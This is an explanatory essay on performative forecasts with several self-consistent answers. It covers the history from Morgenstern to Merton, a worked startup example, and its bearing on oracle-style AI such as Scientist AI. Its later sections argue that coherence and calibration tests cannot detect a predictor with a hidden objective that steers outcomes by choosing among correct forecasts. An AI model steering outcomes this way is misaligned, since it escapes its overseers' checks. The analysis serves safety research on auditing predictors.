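# Multiple coherent fixed points in predictions about outcomes the predictor influences

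## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast is performative when people respond to it in ways that change the probability of the predicted event. A published economic forecast can move the market it describes. A report that a road is clear can attract enough drivers to congest it. Forecasting an eclipse has no effect on the eclipse, which is one reason social forecasting raises problems that astronomy doesn't.

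For some performative forecasts, several different probabilities can each turn out right. If investors read that a young company will probably fail, they keep their money, and the company probably does fail. Had they read that it would probably succeed, they would have invested, and success would have become likely. Either forecast is accurate once it is public, and the facts about the company beforehand do not determine which one to publish. Economists and sociologists argued over such cases for much of the twentieth century. AI safety researchers have returned to these cases because some hope to build systems that predict without pursuing any goal, and whatever determines the choice between two accurate forecasts also determines which outcome becomes likely.

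### The reaction function

A forecaster announces a probability p for a yes-or-no event. The reaction function, g(p), is the probability the event would have if the forecaster announced p. On an ordinary question, g is constant because the announcement doesn't affect the event's probability. A question is performative if the forecast changes the event's probability once people read it, so g varies with p.

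The residual is the distance between p and g(p). If announcing 0.7 leads to a true probability of 0.6, the residual is 0.1, and the forecast is off by that amount purely because of its own effect. A fixed point, or self-consistent answer, is an announcement p for which g(p) = p. Its residual is zero, so the forecast is still right after people have heard it.

The baseline is the probability of the event if the forecaster gives no answer. The curve of g covers only announced forecasts, so the baseline is not a point on it. A forecaster who works out the baseline and then announces it may be wrong, because people react to the announcement.

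We can plot g with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two probabilities are equal. The event is more likely than announced where the curve is above the diagonal, and less likely where it is below.

### Can anyone predict social events?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought performativity made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, so the forecast would no longer hold. Morgenstern thought this problem applied to predictions about society in general, and that better statistics could not remove it.

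Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, in which people's reaction to a forecast makes it come true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the example of an invented bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings, which ruins it. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence the comet's orbit. In a footnote, he used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail.

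Merton called the rumour false, and it was false relative to the baseline, since the bank would have survived had nobody said anything. But it was correct under the reaction function g, because announcing a high probability of collapse produced a high probability of collapse. A confident forecast of survival would presumably have been correct too. Merton warned that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof", but the course of events shows only that the forecast was self-consistent, not that no other forecast would have been. The idea has since gone by several names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, lists among them the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect", from 1957.

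Two papers published in 1954 gave the formal reply to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect because the forecaster keeps them secret. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes their model. Suppliers of a commodity base their expectations about its price partly on the public forecast, and the market price depends on those expectations. The price is therefore a function of the forecast, and a public forecast is correct when this function maps it to itself. Herbert Simon's 1954 paper treated election polls, where voters may switch to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

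Both papers proved that a correct public prediction exists if the reaction is continuous and the quantity stays within bounds. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but school calculus is enough for a single probability. The curve cannot start below the diagonal at p = 0, because no probability is less than 0, and it cannot end above the diagonal at p = 1, because no probability exceeds 1. Since the curve is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

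This answers Morgenstern's argument, whose weak step was to infer that a forecast is wrong because it changes the outcome. In an election where a candidate's supporters stay at home when the forecast looks good, the candidate's chance of winning might be g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the announced forecast. If the forecaster announces 0.9, the chance is 0.45, and if they announce 0.2, it is 0.8. If they allow for the reaction in advance and announce 0.6, the chance is exactly 0.6.

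A correct prediction may exist without anyone ever finding it. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster must know people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, and that each degree of belief gives a different correct prediction. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) weakened even the claim that a correct prediction exists. In its model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Looking back, *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) maintained that "at least one" correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. Morgenstern's question required only one, so whether there could be more did not matter to that dispute, and the existence theorem does not address it.

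### No answer, one answer or several

The shape of g decides how many fixed points there are.

There can be no fixed point if the curve jumps across the diagonal. Suppose a dam has a 0.8 chance of failing this season, or 0.2 if it is repaired, and the authority in charge will repair it if the published probability of failure reaches 0.5. Every announcement below 0.5 is then too low, since the true probability is 0.8, and every announcement of 0.5 or more is too high, since the true probability is 0.2. The smallest possible residual is 0.3. However, the jump occurs only if the forecaster knows the authority's threshold. If the forecaster is unsure of it, the probability of failure averages over the possible thresholds, and g falls steeply but continuously from 0.8 to 0.2, crossing the diagonal once.

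Forecasters who face many cases of the same kind can handle the jump another way. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learner can efficiently find forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests, even when the outcome jumps in response to the forecast or depends on it in any other way, provided the forecasts may be random. With many such dams, the forecaster could toss a coin for each one to decide whether to announce 0.49 or 0.51. The failure rate would be 0.8 among dams given 0.49 and 0.2 among those given 0.51, so the average forecast and the average failure rate would both be 0.50. These forecasts would pass a test that compares the two averages, but fail one that looks only at the dams given 0.49. Randomising also does not produce a self-consistent number for a single dam with a single announcement.

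The function g has exactly one fixed point if its slope stays below 1 in size, meaning that for some number L less than 1, changing the announcement by any amount changes the resulting probability by at most L times as much. There can't be two different fixed points p and q, because g(p) and g(q) would be as far apart as p and q, which the condition forbids. Applying g repeatedly from any starting value converges to the fixed point, because each step multiplies the distance to it by at most L.

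The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A continuous curve that only falls crosses the diagonal exactly once, however steep it is, so a purely self-defeating question has a single self-consistent answer. But if the curve is steep, repeatedly updating the prediction overshoots that answer and oscillates around it instead of settling.

There can be several fixed points only if the reaction to a prediction is self-fulfilling and, over some range, strong. Between two neighbouring fixed points, the real probability rises by exactly as much as the announced probability, so the curve's average slope is 1. Unless the curve follows the diagonal the whole way, its slope must exceed 1 somewhere in between, so in that range raising the announced probability by one percentage point raises the real probability by more than one point. If readers respond only mildly to what they read, there is only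 one fixed point.

### A startup with three correct forecasts

A worked case comes from the mathematician Jobst Heitzig. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and how hard everyone works and how much money arrives depend on it. (Heitzig's own proposal is to report a set of probabilities instead of one.) The reaction function is

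g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

The curve is invented, not fitted to data. The three brackets make the added term zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so those are the fixed points. The last factor keeps the curve rising between 0.05 and 0.95.

| Announced probability p | Resulting probability g(p) | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
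| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Heitzig sets the baseline at 0.4, meaning that the startup has a 40 per cent chance if nobody makes a forecast. Announcing that figure makes it inaccurate. The chance falls to 31 per cent because investors who read "0.4" are more discouraged than investors who read nothing.

The three fixed points differ in stability. A fixed point is stable if announcing a nearby value and then updating repeatedly leads back to it, and unstable if this leads away from it. The forecaster can also do the updating privately before release, by calculating g(p) for a possible announcement p, treating the result as the new p, and repeating until the number stops changing.

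Starting from the baseline figure of 0.40, the sequence runs 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and approaches 0.1. From 0.75 it also falls towards 0.1, but slowly at first, through 0.74, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.68. From 0.85 it rises towards 0.9 through 0.855, 0.859 and 0.864, and from 1.00 it falls towards 0.9 through 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92. So 0.1 and 0.9 are both stable, and the sequence approaches the pessimistic answer, 0.1, from any start below the threshold of 0.8 and the optimistic answer, 0.9, from any start above it.

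This follows from the slope of g at each fixed point. Close to a fixed point, one round of updating multiplies the distance from it by roughly the slope. At 0.1 the slope is 0.49, so the distance roughly halves with each round. At 0.9 the slope is 0.79, so the distance shrinks by about a fifth. At 0.8 the slope is 1.17, so the distance grows by about a sixth.

The instability of 0.8 matters only when the forecast is repeatedly updated. If the forecaster announces 0.8 once and stops there, the startup has an 80 per cent chance, and the forecast is as correct as the other two. A small error near 0.8 also leaves a smaller residual, the gap between the announced probability and the resulting one, than the same error near the low fixed point. Announcing 0.79 leads to a probability of 0.788, a residual of about 0.002, while announcing 0.11 leads to 0.105, a residual of 0.005. Every number between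 0.8 and 0.9 has a residual below 0.005, so a forecaster who can estimate the reaction only to the nearest percentage point could not tell 0.85 from a true fixed point and would find a whole range of high forecasts acceptable.

Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally self-consistent, so anyone who wants to publish one number for the founder needs a criterion besides accuracy. One possible rule is to update from the baseline, which gives 0.1. Another is to choose the prediction under which the startup does best, which gives 0.9. The startup's chance of success differs by 80 percentage points between the two.

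### The same equation in machine learning

For a long time, machine learning theory left out this feedback by assuming that models cannot affect the process that generates their data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) includes it. The paper's opening example is a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, each model produces its own data distribution once it is in use. A model is "performatively stable" if it has the smallest prediction error of all available models on the data its own use generates, so retraining on fresh data would return the same model.

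Suppose a model forecasts a single event and is scored by squared error. If announcing p gives the event probability g(p), the forecast with the least expected error on the resulting outcomes is g(p). Retraining therefore replaces p with g(p), so the forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, g(p) = p. The paper's condition for retraining to converge on a unique stable model reduces, in this case, to the slope of g staying below 1 in absolute value.

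The term "performatively stable" can be misleading, however. It means only that p is a fixed point, which doesn't guarantee that nearby announcements lead back to p. The startup's 0.8, for example, is performatively stable but unstable in the sense used here.

Perdomo and colleagues separate stability from "performative optimality", which means achieving the smallest possible error on the data the model itself generates. A forecaster that minimises this error can do better by influencing the outcome than by predicting its chance correctly. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the coin's chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p when the forecaster announces p. The only fixed point is 0.75, where the expected squared error is 0.188. Announcing about 0.83 lowers the error slightly, to 0.183, even though the true chance is then about 0.77.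 The exaggerated forecast makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds.

### An AI system that only predicts

Scientist AI, a proposal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a system that would explain and predict but have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals and may acquire some that nobody intended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, in which a trained network, the Predictor, gives probabilities, and ordinary code around it, the Scaffold, decides which answer to release, if any. Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed body of data and a prior (the weights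 given to hypotheses before seeing the data), and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. For performative questions, the design requires a released probability p to equal the Predictor's own estimate for the event given do(answer = p), where "do" means that the announcement is treated as set from outside, not as evidence about the world. This is the equation g(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate of g in place of the real one, and the 2026 paper notes that it may have several solutions or none.

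Any such system might still have a hidden objective, meaning a preference over outcomes that shapes its answers although nobody specified or disclosed it. One proposed source of evidence is a coherence test, which checks whether answers to related questions obey the laws of probability. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and a claim should never come out less likely than a stronger claim that implies it. The reasoning is that if the data and the prior fix one probability for each question, an answer skewed towards some outcome is wrong, and it will be inconsistent with the answers to related questions unless those are skewed to match. The 2026 paper applies this to the Predictor's explanations, which consist of explicit statements, each with a probability. A plausible rationale that does not support its conclusion must violate the consistency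 constraints among those probabilities, and training penalises the violation. The paper also suggests checking that answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation and respect contradiction and entailment, mainly to test whether the Predictor has understood the statements.

The argument assumes there is one right answer to depart from. The 2025 paper requires each query to have only one valid probability, because several equally correct ones would leave room for a hidden process to manipulate outcomes. In the startup example, every question of the form "how likely is success if the forecaster announces p?" meets this requirement, since g(p) is a single number, but the question the founder asked does not.

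## What coherence tests show on such questions

An auditor who wonders why a forecaster told the founder 0.9 and not 0.1 may start with coherence tests, which need no outcome data and so can be run before the startup succeeds or fails. On performative questions, these tests expose some errors, but they can't distinguish between the fixed points. In their usual form, they also flag forecasters who have made no mistake.

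### Four rules and the theorem behind them

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) apply ten such tests to language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Four rules are enough for the startup example. Let X be the event that investors fund the startup's next round. P(success | X) is then the probability that the startup succeeds given that they do.

- Complement: P(success) + P(failure) = 1.
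- Conjunction: P(success and X) is no larger than P(success) or P(X), and no smaller than P(success) + P(X) − 1.
- Total probability: P(success) = P(X) × P(success | X) + P(not X) × P(success | not X).
- Bayes' rule: P(X | success) = P(X) × P(success | X) / P(success).

A Dutch book is a set of bets, placed at the forecaster's own probabilities, that makes money for the bettor whatever happens. If a forecaster gives success 0.6 and failure 0.5, a bettor can sell the forecaster a contract on each that pays 1 if the event occurs, collecting 1.10 and paying out exactly 1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution yields all of them. Answers that fit one distribution therefore pass every coherence test. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to measure incoherence.

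### Why every fixed point passes

For each answer p it could announce, the forecaster assigns a probability to every related event, including that investors fund the next round, that the startup succeeds if they do, and that it succeeds if they don't. These probabilities are the forecaster's beliefs given do(answer = p), and we call the whole set the package for p.

The proof takes two steps. First, after the announcement is set to p in a model of the world, the probabilities of the possible outcomes still add up to 1. They form a single distribution, P_p, so everything in the package obeys the laws of probability. Second, the package's probability of success, P_p(success), is g(p) by definition, while the founder hears p. At a fixed point g(p) = p, so the two numbers are the same. The public answer and all the related answers then come from P_p, and by de Finetti's theorem no Dutch book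 exists against them.

The argument holds for any fixed point p, however the forecaster arrived at it, so it applies equally to a forecaster who tossed a coin and to one who wants the startup to fail.

The startup therefore has three complete packages. The funding figures below are invented, like the reaction function, but each column adds up to the fixed point at the top.

| | Announced 0.1 | Announced 0.8 | Announced 0.9 |
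|---|---|---|---|
| Investors fund the next round (X) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Success, given X | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Success, given not X | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Success and X | 0.055 | 0.774 | 0.8835 |
| Success and not X | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.0165 |
| Success in total | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Failure | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the column for 0.9, the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1. The probability that a startup both gets funding and succeeds is 0.8835. This is below the probabilities of success (0.90) and funding (0.95), and above their sum minus 1, which is 0.85. Total probability gives 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.33 = 0.90 for success. Bayes' rule gives a 0.98 probability that a startup that succeeded had funding.

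The column for 0.1 is just as coherent. Total probability gives 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.10, and Bayes' rule gives a 0.55 chance that a successful startup had funding. The two columns give different probabilities for nearly everything about the company's future, but an auditor who sees only one of them will find nothing wrong.

Asking about the announcement itself doesn't help either. Given do(answer = 0.9), the probability that the published forecast is 0.9 is 1. A total-probability test that splits on this event becomes 0.9 = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × (anything), so the forecaster's beliefs about other announcements don't affect the result. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) make a related distinction between being right about conditions that can still arise after a forecast and being right about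 conditions that the forecast has ruled out, which nobody will observe.

### Calibration

Calibration against outcome data doesn't distinguish between the fixed points. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Suppose there are 1,000 startups like the founder's, with no influence on each other. If the forecaster announces 0.1 for all of them, about 100 succeed. If it announces 0.9 for all of them, about 900 succeed. If it announces 0.1 for 500 of them and 0.9 for the rest, about 50 of the first group and 450 of the second succeed. The forecaster is calibrated in all three cases, although the number of successes ranges from about 100 to about 900. Both announcements also have the same expected squared error, 0.09.

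Passing stricter versions of calibration also doesn't show whether forecasts influenced the outcomes. For yes-or-no events, a forecaster passes the accuracy tests that Perdomo studies exactly when none of them can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the forecaster's own probabilities. Someone looking at the data might then conclude that the forecasts are very good and have no influence.

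Forecasts can pass calibration tests and still be inaccurate. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is the announced number plus 0.01 for announcements up to 0.5, and the announced number minus 0.01 above that. A forecaster who randomises between numbers just below and just above 0.5 satisfies, to any desired precision, every calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast. The expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting, whereas announcing 0 would have reduced it to 0.01.

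### Errors that the tests expose

A coherence test can expose a residual. Suppose the forecaster announces a 0.5 chance that the startup will succeed, and this announcement makes the actual chance 0.42. If the auditor asks how likely failure is given do(answer = 0.5), an honest forecaster says 0.58. This and the published 0.5 add up to 1.08, which exceeds 1 by the residual of 0.08. Any announcement that isn't a fixed point leaves such a gap, as long as the forecaster answers the related questions honestly.

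A coherence test detects the gap only if its tolerance is small enough. Language models rarely give perfectly consistent answers, so Paleka and colleagues allow some slack. They count a violation once the profit that a bettor can guarantee under a logarithmic pricing rule reaches 0.01, which corresponds to giving an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. By their formula, the gap at an announcement of 0.5 scores only 0.006, and the gap at 0.4, where the residual is near its largest, scores 0.009. Every announcement from 0.03 to 0.98 would pass their complement test, so an auditor of this startup would need a much lower threshold.

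How small a gap a coherence test can detect depends on the model. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as guaranteed profit per unit staked, using questions about stock returns. Across 15 models, they found averages from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On that scale, the gap at 0.5 corresponds to 0.04. The comparison is rough because their averages come from sets of 14 events, but it suggests that the gap would be easy to detect in the most coherent of these models and indistinguishable from noise in the least coherent.

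The tests can also expose a forecaster that mixes answers from two packages. Suppose a forecaster announces a 0.9 probability of success but answers the questions about funding as if it had announced 0.1. By the law of total probability, those answers imply a success probability of 0.1, which contradicts the announcement. A success probability of 0.9 and a funding probability of 0.1 are compatible on their own, since a company can succeed without investors. The auditor finds the contradiction only by also asking for the probability of success with funding and without it. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to a set can raise their measure of incoherence but never lower it.

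Language models may well mix answers from different fixed points by accident, because each conversation starts afresh. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put related forecasting questions to three models, first in separate chats and then together in one. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These questions were not performative. On a performative question, a model could also settle on a different fixed point in each chat, which would add to the incoherence.

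Coherence tests cannot detect a falsehood that is consistent across a forecaster's answers. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is coherent but absurdly certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Similarly, the forecaster who announces 0.5 could shift its answers about funding until they total 0.5, and it would pass every coherence test. Calibration does help in this case, because only 42 per cent of the startups given 0.5 would succeed.

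Having multiple fixed points limits what coherence tests can reveal about a hidden objective. If the fixed points are 0.1 and 0.9, a forecaster who announces 0.5 to suit a preference has to skew the related answers to match. But a forecaster who prefers 0.9 to 0.1 can announce 0.9 and answer every related question truthfully.

Some questions have no fixed point, so an auditor will find incoherence whichever number the forecaster gives. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* discusses a pure case, the sentence π, "The probability of π is less than 1/2." If the probability is below one half, the sentence is true and its probability should be 1. If the probability is one half or more, the sentence is false and its probability should be 0. According to the paper, Caie used the sentence in 2013 to argue against requiring coherent probabilities. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability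 and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgement in a case like this. That seems the better lesson for the dam whose repair depends on the forecast, where the residual is at least 0.3, because the fault lies in demanding a single number, not in the forecaster. If the sentence instead claimed a probability of at least one half, it would have two coherent answers, 0 and 1, and nothing to decide between them.

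### False alarms on honest forecasters

Suppose two founders run companies so alike that the same reaction function describes both. One founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and the forecaster answers 0.9. The other asks how likely his company is to fail, and the forecaster again answers 0.9, which implies a 0.1 chance of success. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are self-consistent forecasts of success for these companies. Over many such pairs, nine in ten of the founders who asked about success would succeed, and nine in ten of those who asked about failure would fail.

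An auditor who treats these as answers to a question and its opposite will find that the probabilities add up to 1.8 and report a large violation of coherence. The same can happen with a single company if the auditor asks about success in one session and failure in another, and the forecaster assumes each answer is the one investors will read.

No Dutch book exists here. A bettor who sells a success contract on the first company and a failure contract on the second collects 1.80, but pays out 1.80 on average and may have to pay out 2. The ordinary complement test guarantees a profit because exactly one of the two contracts pays, which is certain only if both refer to the same company after the same announcement.

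Correcting the supposed mistake would replace two correct forecasts with two wrong ones. One standard repair changes inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent ones. For 0.9 and 0.9, the nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.5 and 0.5, but a startup with a published forecast of 0.5 has a 0.42 chance.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that this kind of repair cut squared error by only 2.8 per cent, even on ordinary questions. Using a small language model that reads the forecaster's reasoning before reconciling its answers cut the error by 9.3 per cent and reduced violations by 82 to 90 per cent. But this method also aims at one true distribution that stays the same whatever the forecaster says.

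Private tests cause a different false alarm. If only the auditor sees the answer, it can't influence investors, and the startup stays at its baseline of 0.4. The right answer to give the auditor is then 0.4, while the right answer to publish is one of the fixed points. An auditor who compares a test answer of 0.4 with a published answer of 0.9 sees a forecaster that behaves differently when someone is checking it. Bengio and colleagues mention the ability to detect an evaluation and adjust to it among the worrying signs in current AI systems, but on a performative question an honest forecaster has to adjust its answer to who will see it.

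A forecaster who doesn't know whether anyone will read the answer should give yet another answer. If it is equally likely to be read or not, the startup's chance after an announcement of p is halfway between g(p) and 0.4. That curve has only one fixed point, near 0.32.

Checks across paraphrases and translations can give wrong results for a similar reason. An English forecast and a French one may reach different investors, who react differently, so the correct answers may differ even though the question is the same.

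None of the recent tests of language models deals with these cases. Paleka and colleagues define a forecaster as a function from questions to probabilities, and this definition does not include the announcement of the forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) calculates its consistency scores from only the listed outcomes and the stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar, and Filbry and colleagues, check whether a single distribution over outcomes fits all the answers. This was reasonable for their purposes, because the models' answers went to researchers rather than to the investors or voters concerned, so the forecasts could hardly have changed the events. But a good score on these benchmarks is little evidence about a forecaster whose answers many people read and act on.

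### The valid form of the tests

The false alarms disappear if the auditor conditions every question on the same announced answer. In the notation of the proof, the four rules become:

- P_p(success) + P_p(failure) = 1.
- P_p(success and X) is no larger than P_p(success) or P_p(X), and no smaller than their sum minus 1.
- P_p(success) = P_p(X) × P_p(success | X) + P_p(not X) × P_p(success | not X).
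- P_p(X | success) = P_p(X) × P_p(success | X) / P_p(success).

One more check, p = P_p(success), requires the published answer p to equal the package's probability of success if p is published. Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast by this equation, and the Scientist AI design imposes it as a formal constraint on released answers. The pair of 0.9 answers no longer signals incoherence, because the forecaster gave them after different announcements and the auditor has no reason to add them up. Conditioning also removes the conflict between private and public answers, because a private question about what would follow from a published 0.9 specifies what investors have read.

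The auditor must treat the announcement as an intervention, not as evidence. When a calibrated weather forecaster says 90 per cent, it rains on 90 per cent of those days, and the same holds for every other number she uses. The probability of rain given that she said p is therefore p, although her forecasts have no effect on the weather. If the equation treated her announcement as evidence, all her possible answers would look self-consistent and the test would be useless. Under do(answer = p), the announcement gives no information about the weather, so the chance of rain is the same for every p. Heitzig makes the same point in a footnote, recommending the intervention wherever an oracle regards its report as a product of earlier causes such as its own parameters.

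The auditor also has to keep the related answers private. If the forecaster publishes a 0.95 chance of funding next to the 0.9 chance of success, investors read both numbers, so the supposition has to cover both. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by requiring the Predictor to answer questions about one event on the supposition that it has released a particular answer about another.

Some comparisons between packages are still valid. In Bengio and colleagues' design, supposing an announcement may change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but never for past ones. The probability that the founder has already sold a company must therefore be the same given do(0.1) and do(0.9).

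Boeken and colleagues show when this extends to the future. If the forecast affected success only through funding, and nothing else influenced both, then P(success | X) would be the same after every announcement. In the startup's packages it rises from 0.55 to 0.93, because the forecast also affects how hard everyone works. An auditor who knows how the forecast affects success can check for such agreement and catch a forecaster who misunderstands the causes. All three of the startup's packages can pass this check too.

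### How much freedom is left

With one startup, the forecaster has two stable packages. With n unrelated startups, it has two for each and can combine them freely. Startups are unrelated here if the forecast for one has no effect on the others and their fortunes are independent. The probability of any joint outcome is then the product of the separate probabilities, so every combination of fixed points gives a single distribution and passes every coherence test. There are therefore 2ⁿ coherent packages, which is 1,024 for ten startups and 1,048,576 for twenty. If the forecaster may also use the unstable answer, 0.8, there are about 3.5 billion for twenty startups.

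The expected number of successes among twenty startups ranges from 2, if the forecaster announces 0.1 for all of them, to 18, if it announces 0.9 for all. If it announces 0.1 for some and 0.9 for others, it also determines which ones are likely to succeed. An auditor checking for bias would have to test the selection rule statistically, by looking for a pattern across the twenty choices, because a coherence test would not detect it.

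The number of stable sets of answers depends on how many separate reactions there are, not on how many questions the auditor asks. Fifty questions about one startup's funding, hiring and sales still leave two stable sets, because the announced answer determines the rest.

Links between companies usually reduce the number of coherent combinations further. Suppose the twenty startups all depend on one fund that can back a single company, and the fund picks at random among those with a forecast of 0.9. If the forecaster announces 0.9 for two of them, each has an even chance of funding. With a 0.93 chance of success if funded and 0.33 if not, each has a 0.63 chance overall, so 0.9 is no longer correct for either. The forecaster can therefore announce 0.9 for at most one company. Of the million or so combinations, 21 remain coherent: one in which every startup gets 0.1, and twenty in which a single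 startup gets 0.9. If the companies instead supply each other and can only succeed or fail together, two combinations remain coherent.

Coupling can also create a choice between correct answers when each question alone has only one. Suppose a phone maker and the firm that writes its apps each have a 0.9 chance of success if the other's published forecast is at least 0.5, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Neither firm's chance depends on its own forecast. If either firm's forecast is held constant, the question about the other firm has exactly one correct answer, so an auditor who examined the two questions separately would call both ordinary. But the forecaster can correctly announce 0.9 for both firms or 0.1 for both.

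## The view that choosing a fixed point is an act a hidden objective could steer

Telling the founder that her company has a 0.9 chance of surviving helps it survive, telling her 0.1 helps sink it, and either forecast would be correct. Some AI safety researchers conclude that choosing between such forecasts is an action, even for a system whose only task is prediction. If so, an undisclosed preference about outcomes could influence the choice without making any answer false.

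Heitzig states the view most directly, objecting that self-consistency often leaves an oracle (a system that only answers questions) with several answers to pick from. Heitzig calls any rule that the system uses to pick one "discretion", and argues that a capable system could use this discretion to steer towards outcomes it favours, such as a world that is easier to predict. The objection is not to influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers.

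The argument has five steps:

1. On some performative questions, several fixed points pass every coherence test and are equally well calibrated.
2. A forecaster who must publish one number therefore needs something besides coherence and calibration to settle which one.
3. Whatever settles it also changes the world. For the founder, the difference is 80 percentage points.
4. If it regularly favours one kind of outcome, it has the same effects as a preference for that outcome.
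5. Tests of coherence and calibration give the same results whether or not such a preference is at work.

The tie between fixed points follows from de Finetti's theorem and the definition of calibration, and the effect on the founder follows from arithmetic. Critics have more room to look for evidence that favours one fixed point over another, or to deny that a regular effect amounts to anything like a preference.

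### Whether evidence can favour one answer

Philosophers have discussed the same tie in the case of a single person's beliefs. William James imagined a climber in the Alps whose only way out is a leap. If he is confident, his nerve holds and he makes it, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, and falls. Either belief would turn out true, and he has no earlier leaps to go by. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, describes James as permitting people in such cases to believe whatever suits their needs.

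Antill uses a more artificial example, in which a millionaire offers you a million dollars on condition that you expect to become a millionaire. If you believe that you will become one, your belief and the offer are excellent evidence that you will, and if you believe that you won't, you have equally good evidence for that. A rule therefore permits both beliefs if it lets you adopt any belief that your evidence will support once you hold it.

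A stricter rule would permit only beliefs that the evidence supports beforehand. The philosopher Paul Grice objected to self-fulfilling beliefs on this ground. If my going to London depends on my accepting that I will go, I can't have satisfactory evidence that I will go until I have accepted it. The rule seems to favour disbelief, because nobody has yet formed the belief that would lead to the money or the journey. Antill replies that the rule treats the evidence as complete before deliberation starts, although the conclusion will be part of the evidence. In Antill's view, the evidence in these cases does not support belief, disbelief or even suspended judgement.

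The stricter rule fails in the case of the founder's forecaster. Before any announcement, the evidence supports the baseline of 0.4, so under the rule the forecaster should publish 0.4, despite knowing that it will be wrong once published.

The philosopher David Velleman defines epistemic freedom as "freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong" (quoted in Fernandes, 2016, *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*). In one of his examples, a doctor predicts where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse acts on the prediction. Within reason, the doctor will be right whatever he predicts. Velleman thinks this is true even if the doctor's total evidence proves where the patient will end up, because a different prediction would have led the nurse to take the patient elsewhere.

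The fact that a computer program's code and inputs normally determine its answer does not show that it has no choice to make. Anyone who knew the code and inputs could work out which forecast the program will give the founder, and hence the one probability that success really has. But with a different selection rule, the program would have given a different forecast that was also correct. A deterministic forecaster can therefore face a future that is "epistemically open", meaning that the present facts do not dictate how we must describe it in order to be correct. In the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman, who distinguishes such a future from one that the laws of nature leave open.

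Velleman also identified decisions with beliefs of this kind. On his account, deciding to stay up reading is forming the belief that you will, knowing that the belief will make itself true. This gives only limited support for calling the choice of a fixed point an act, because the account covers only beliefs about one's own conduct. Those beliefs come true because people want to know what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect. A forecast about someone else's company comes true through the actions of investors and staff, so the forecaster's choice resembles a decision in Velleman's sense but is not one.

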